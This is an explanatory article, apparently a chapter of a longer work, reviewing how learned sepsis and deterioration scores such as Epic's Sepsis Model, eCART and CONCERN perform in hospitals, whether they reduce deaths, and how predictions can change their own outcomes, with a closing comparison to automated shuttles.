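Hospitals have acted on learned risk scores for years, and some have checked whether doing so reduces deaths. Their results show how a score performs when busy staff have to respond to it every day.

### From the patient's record to treatment

Some hospital scores warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Others warn of any serious deterioration, such as one that leads to a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward. The software reads vital signs, laboratory results and other entries from the patient's electronic record, and typically recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert, examines the patient and decides whether to order tests or start treatment.

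In dynamic risk management terms, the software handles analysis, and clinicians handle planning and action. An alert can help a patient only if it changes what a clinician does. The clinician's orders also go into the record, and the software may use them to calculate the next score.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or two-thirds. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely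 used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Even the correct alerts added little. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Clinicians would have had to check 38 patients with alerts to find one of these 183.

One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered its billing-code definition of sepsis too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

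### Alerts that come after the doctor has noticed

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same model identified sepsis before clinicians suspected it. The study covered 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. It treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

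| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the alerts were correct about as often as if the hospital had picked patients at random. Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model relied on clinicians' judgement. Antibiotics were one of its inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment.

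This is probably only part of the explanation. A simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also got worse, falling from 0.60 to 0.51, because less information is available early in a stay. The researchers used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off, which may also have contributed. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, whereas those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5, so the model probably had more chances to give a high score to someone without sepsis. In the first row, the bias runs the other way, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours. Elapsed time distorted the tests of robot monitors in much the same way.

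Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same sepsis model with different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

### What the second version changed

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of adding up weighted inputs, and each health system can tune it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers excluded scores produced after clinicians first suspected sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases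 it detected, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians.

Using the same score, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

Even with local thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients who set off an alert developed sepsis. If every reading above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to deal with 24 to 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. A patient whose score stays high for a day can set off 96 alerts. Silencing the software for eight hours after each alert reduces these to three, but the remaining alerts are no more likely to be correct.

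The study's definition of sepsis also depends on what clinicians do. A patient counts as a case only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both can raise its own chance of being counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed from earlier years, which suggests this effect was small. However, a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would not count as a missed case.

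The recorded time of onset can also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the recorded onset. An alert two hours before the recorded onset might therefore come five hours after a good clinician would have started antibiotics.

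### The rise in alerts during COVID-19

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the old model's alerts before and after each hospital group saw its first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before that case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a higher share of seriously ill patients. If nothing else had changed, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a rate of 14%. The further rise to 21% must have come from patients who were sicker or whom the model scored as sicker.

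Some of the extra alerts were probably correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis linked to the virus in 28% of hospital stays with a positive test. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their count doesn't show how many alerts were correct. Even correct alerts can become unmanageable when staff have no time to respond. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

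### Learned scores against a simple one

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and a nurse can calculate it without a computer. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared it with five other scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses. The study counted patients as deteriorating if they died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The table shows the results at high thresholds, chosen to give all six scores similar false-alarm rates per reading.

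| Score | Type | AUROC | Patients with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Learned | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Simple | 0.831 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Simple | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Learned | 0.828 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Learned | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
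| MEWS | Simple | 0.757 | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

The best learned score clearly beat NEWS, a sum that hospitals can use for free, but Epic's score did worse than NEWS. The warning times exaggerate the differences between scores because the researchers counted every missed deterioration as zero hours of warning. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations, so its median warning time had to be zero, however early its correct alerts came.

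The study has a conflict of interest, since its researchers include staff of AgileMD, the company behind eCART. The comparison may also have favoured eCART because the researchers calculated its scores afterwards, while the hospitals showed the Epic and Rothman scores to staff at the time. If staff responded to those scores and prevented a deterioration, a correct warning would count as a false alarm. However, results were similar at campuses with and without mobile alerts, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

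Edelson and colleagues reported in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared only two general early-warning scores, eCART and the Rothman Index. The Epic score was the most widely available and had not gone through the agency's review.

### Do fewer patients die?

A score can rank patients well by risk without improving their outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of sepsis alerts in emergency care, found that only 3 of its 11 studies measured patient outcomes after a hospital introduced the alerts.

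One of the three was a study of TREWS, a learned sepsis alert that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. But the study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may respond fastest when the diagnosis is clear or the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival even without the alert.

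*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) illustrates a further problem with this design, which is that a patient whose heart stopped before anyone arrived could be counted in the group without a response. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. About 15 of these patients (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest, compared with about 31 (2.07%) of the others. If only eight of those 31 would have been reassessed or treated had their hearts not stopped first, that would account for the whole difference. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but such adjustments can't easily correct for this problem.

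Researchers compared outcomes before and after an emergency department began using COMPOSER, another learned sepsis alert. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points and that staff followed the recommended treatment steps more often. Other changes in care over the same period could also have contributed.

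Alerts can lower the measured death rate among sepsis patients without saving anyone. Suppose 140 of 1,000 diagnosed patients die, and an alert then leads doctors to diagnose 160 milder cases they would have overlooked, 3 of which are fatal. The death rate drops from 14% to 12.3%, though just as many people die as would have without the alert. Counting deaths among all patients who arrive at the hospital would avoid this error.

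COMPOSER also uses conformal thresholds to detect patients who differ too much from those in its training data, and gives no score for them. This should reduce false alarms, but the fall in deaths doesn't show how much withholding scores contributed.

Abstention also leaves some patients without a warning. For example, Epic's second version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the share caught there falls from 60% to 42%. Staff need to understand what a missing score means, since some clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have read a withheld prediction as reassurance.

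### The CONCERN trial

The strongest favourable evidence comes from a randomised trial of CONCERN, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025). CONCERN looks for signs that nurses are worried. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes, sometimes before the vital signs change. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* reports that colleagues rarely read those notes. CONCERN turns the pattern of checks and notes into an hourly score and shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red marker.

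The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 clinical units, about half of them with CONCERN. According to *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* (Becker's Hospital Review), patients in units with the score had a 35.6% lower risk of death and 11.2% shorter stays. Liu, who summarised the trial for doctors, specifies that the 35.6% refers to instantaneous risk, the risk at any given moment for patients still in hospital. If 2% of patients would otherwise die, a reduction of this size would prevent roughly 7 deaths per 1,000 patients.

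Random assignment makes it much easier to attribute this result to the score, because sicker patients or better staff are unlikely to end up mostly in one group. But the trial randomised 74 units rather than individual patients, so chance differences between units matter more than they would if the 60,893 stays had been randomised separately. All the units belonged to two health systems, and staff elsewhere may respond to the markers differently.

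CONCERN also shows the limits of Kamran and colleagues' test. A score that reflects what a clinician already suspects adds little if that clinician receives it, but it can still be useful if it makes a doctor aware of a nurse's concern.

Other randomised trials have had mixed results. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a trial with 19,116 patients in which alerts identified high-risk patients accurately, but sending the alerts to the nurse manager didn't reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 598 sepsis patients in which an alert also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. These trials suggest that who receives an alert and what they can do about it matter as much as the alert's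 accuracy.

Researchers can also study the effect of alerts by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. These patients are about equally ill, but only those above the threshold set off an alert, so a difference in outcome is probably due to the response. Edelson and colleagues mention a small study at Stanford in which patients who crossed the threshold of Epic's deterioration score seemed less likely than those who didn't to need more intensive care. If the alerts had no effect, the patients above the threshold should have been more likely to need it, because higher scores should mean sicker patients.

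*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for another randomised trial, in which groups of patients switch from usual care to alerts at different, randomly chosen times. This design can separate the effect of the alerts from general improvements in care.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

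If an alert leads to successful treatment, the patient doesn't deteriorate, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are breathing unusually fast. Without early treatment, 300 of these 1,000 deteriorate, along with 180 of the other 9,000. A model learns these rates and gives the two groups scores of 30% and 2%. The hospital sets its threshold at 20% and treats every patient who scores above it, which prevents two-thirds of the deteriorations in the fast-breathing group.

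| | Before the alerts | With the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among the 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Deteriorations among the 9,000 | 180 | 180 |
| Alerts that appear correct | 30% | 10% |
| Apparent miss rate | 38% | 64% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The alerts have prevented 200 patients from deteriorating, but the model now looks worse on every measure. If the hospital withdraws it for that reason, it will again see the 200 deteriorations that the alerts had been preventing.

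Retraining the model on the new data is no better. It would learn that fast-breathing patients have a risk of only 10%, just as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was protective. Their scores would fall below the threshold, nobody would treat them early, and 300 would deteriorate again. Retraining on those outcomes would bring the alerts back. The model could keep switching the alerts on and off, and patients would suffer in every period without them.

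The reverse can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter survival, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

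In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without. When the hospital stops treating the fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. Retraining would lower the predicted survival of patients with fast-growing tumours from 40% to 20%, which would seem to justify withholding treatment. Unlike in the previous example with alerts, this error doesn't reverse itself, because the hospital no longer has treated patients with fast-growing tumours whose survival could correct the prediction.

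Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either the treatments didn't change, or they changed only for patients on whom they have no effect. In the sepsis-alert example, a score of 30% could have stayed accurate only if early treatment had no effect. Their proofs cover a simple case with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, so the rules for interpreting a rise or fall in AUROC may not hold in more complicated settings.

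A falling AUROC can therefore mean that alerts are working, but it can equally mean that conditions have changed or that the model was never good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this feedback affects how to interpret results like the AUROC of 0.63 that Wong, Otles and colleagues reported in 2021. Successful alerts are an unlikely explanation for that figure, because Kamran and colleagues report that the 2021 study had removed the stays in which alerts could have reached clinicians.

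As well as monitoring a score's accuracy, hospitals need to record which treatments patients received and how they fared, ideally in a randomised comparison. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This works only while the records still contain similar patients whose treatment didn't depend on the score.

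### From wards to machines

This feedback can be stronger when a machine responds automatically. In the cardiac-arrest study, clinicians responded to about half of the alerts, so some patients who did not get a prompt response were available for comparison. A shuttle that brakes at every alarm provides no cases of an alarm without braking, so a predictor retrained on its recordings could learn that the pedestrians the shuttle brakes for are safe to approach.

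Engineers also need a version of Kamran and colleagues' test. A predictor trained on buses with human drivers could learn to recognise the driver's reaction, as with recordings of near misses, much as Epic's model may have relied on antibiotic orders. It would do well in shadow mode but lose that clue once the driver was removed. To detect this, engineers can evaluate the predictor only on scores it gave before the driver reacted.

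A bus company could randomise which shuttles use a predictor, as the CONCERN trial did with hospital units. If 2% of hospital stays end in death, 60,000 stays include about 1,200 deaths. But injuries are so rare in a small shuttle fleet that the company would have to compare near misses or hard braking instead.

Alert fatigue affects people, so it isn't a problem for a shuttle that responds to alarms automatically. But the shuttle also has no equivalent of the nurse who can examine a patient before anyone gives antibiotics. A hospital can tolerate seven false alerts for every correct one if each requires only a quick check, whereas a shuttle that brakes hard at every alert would put its passengers through seven unnecessary braking events for each necessary one.
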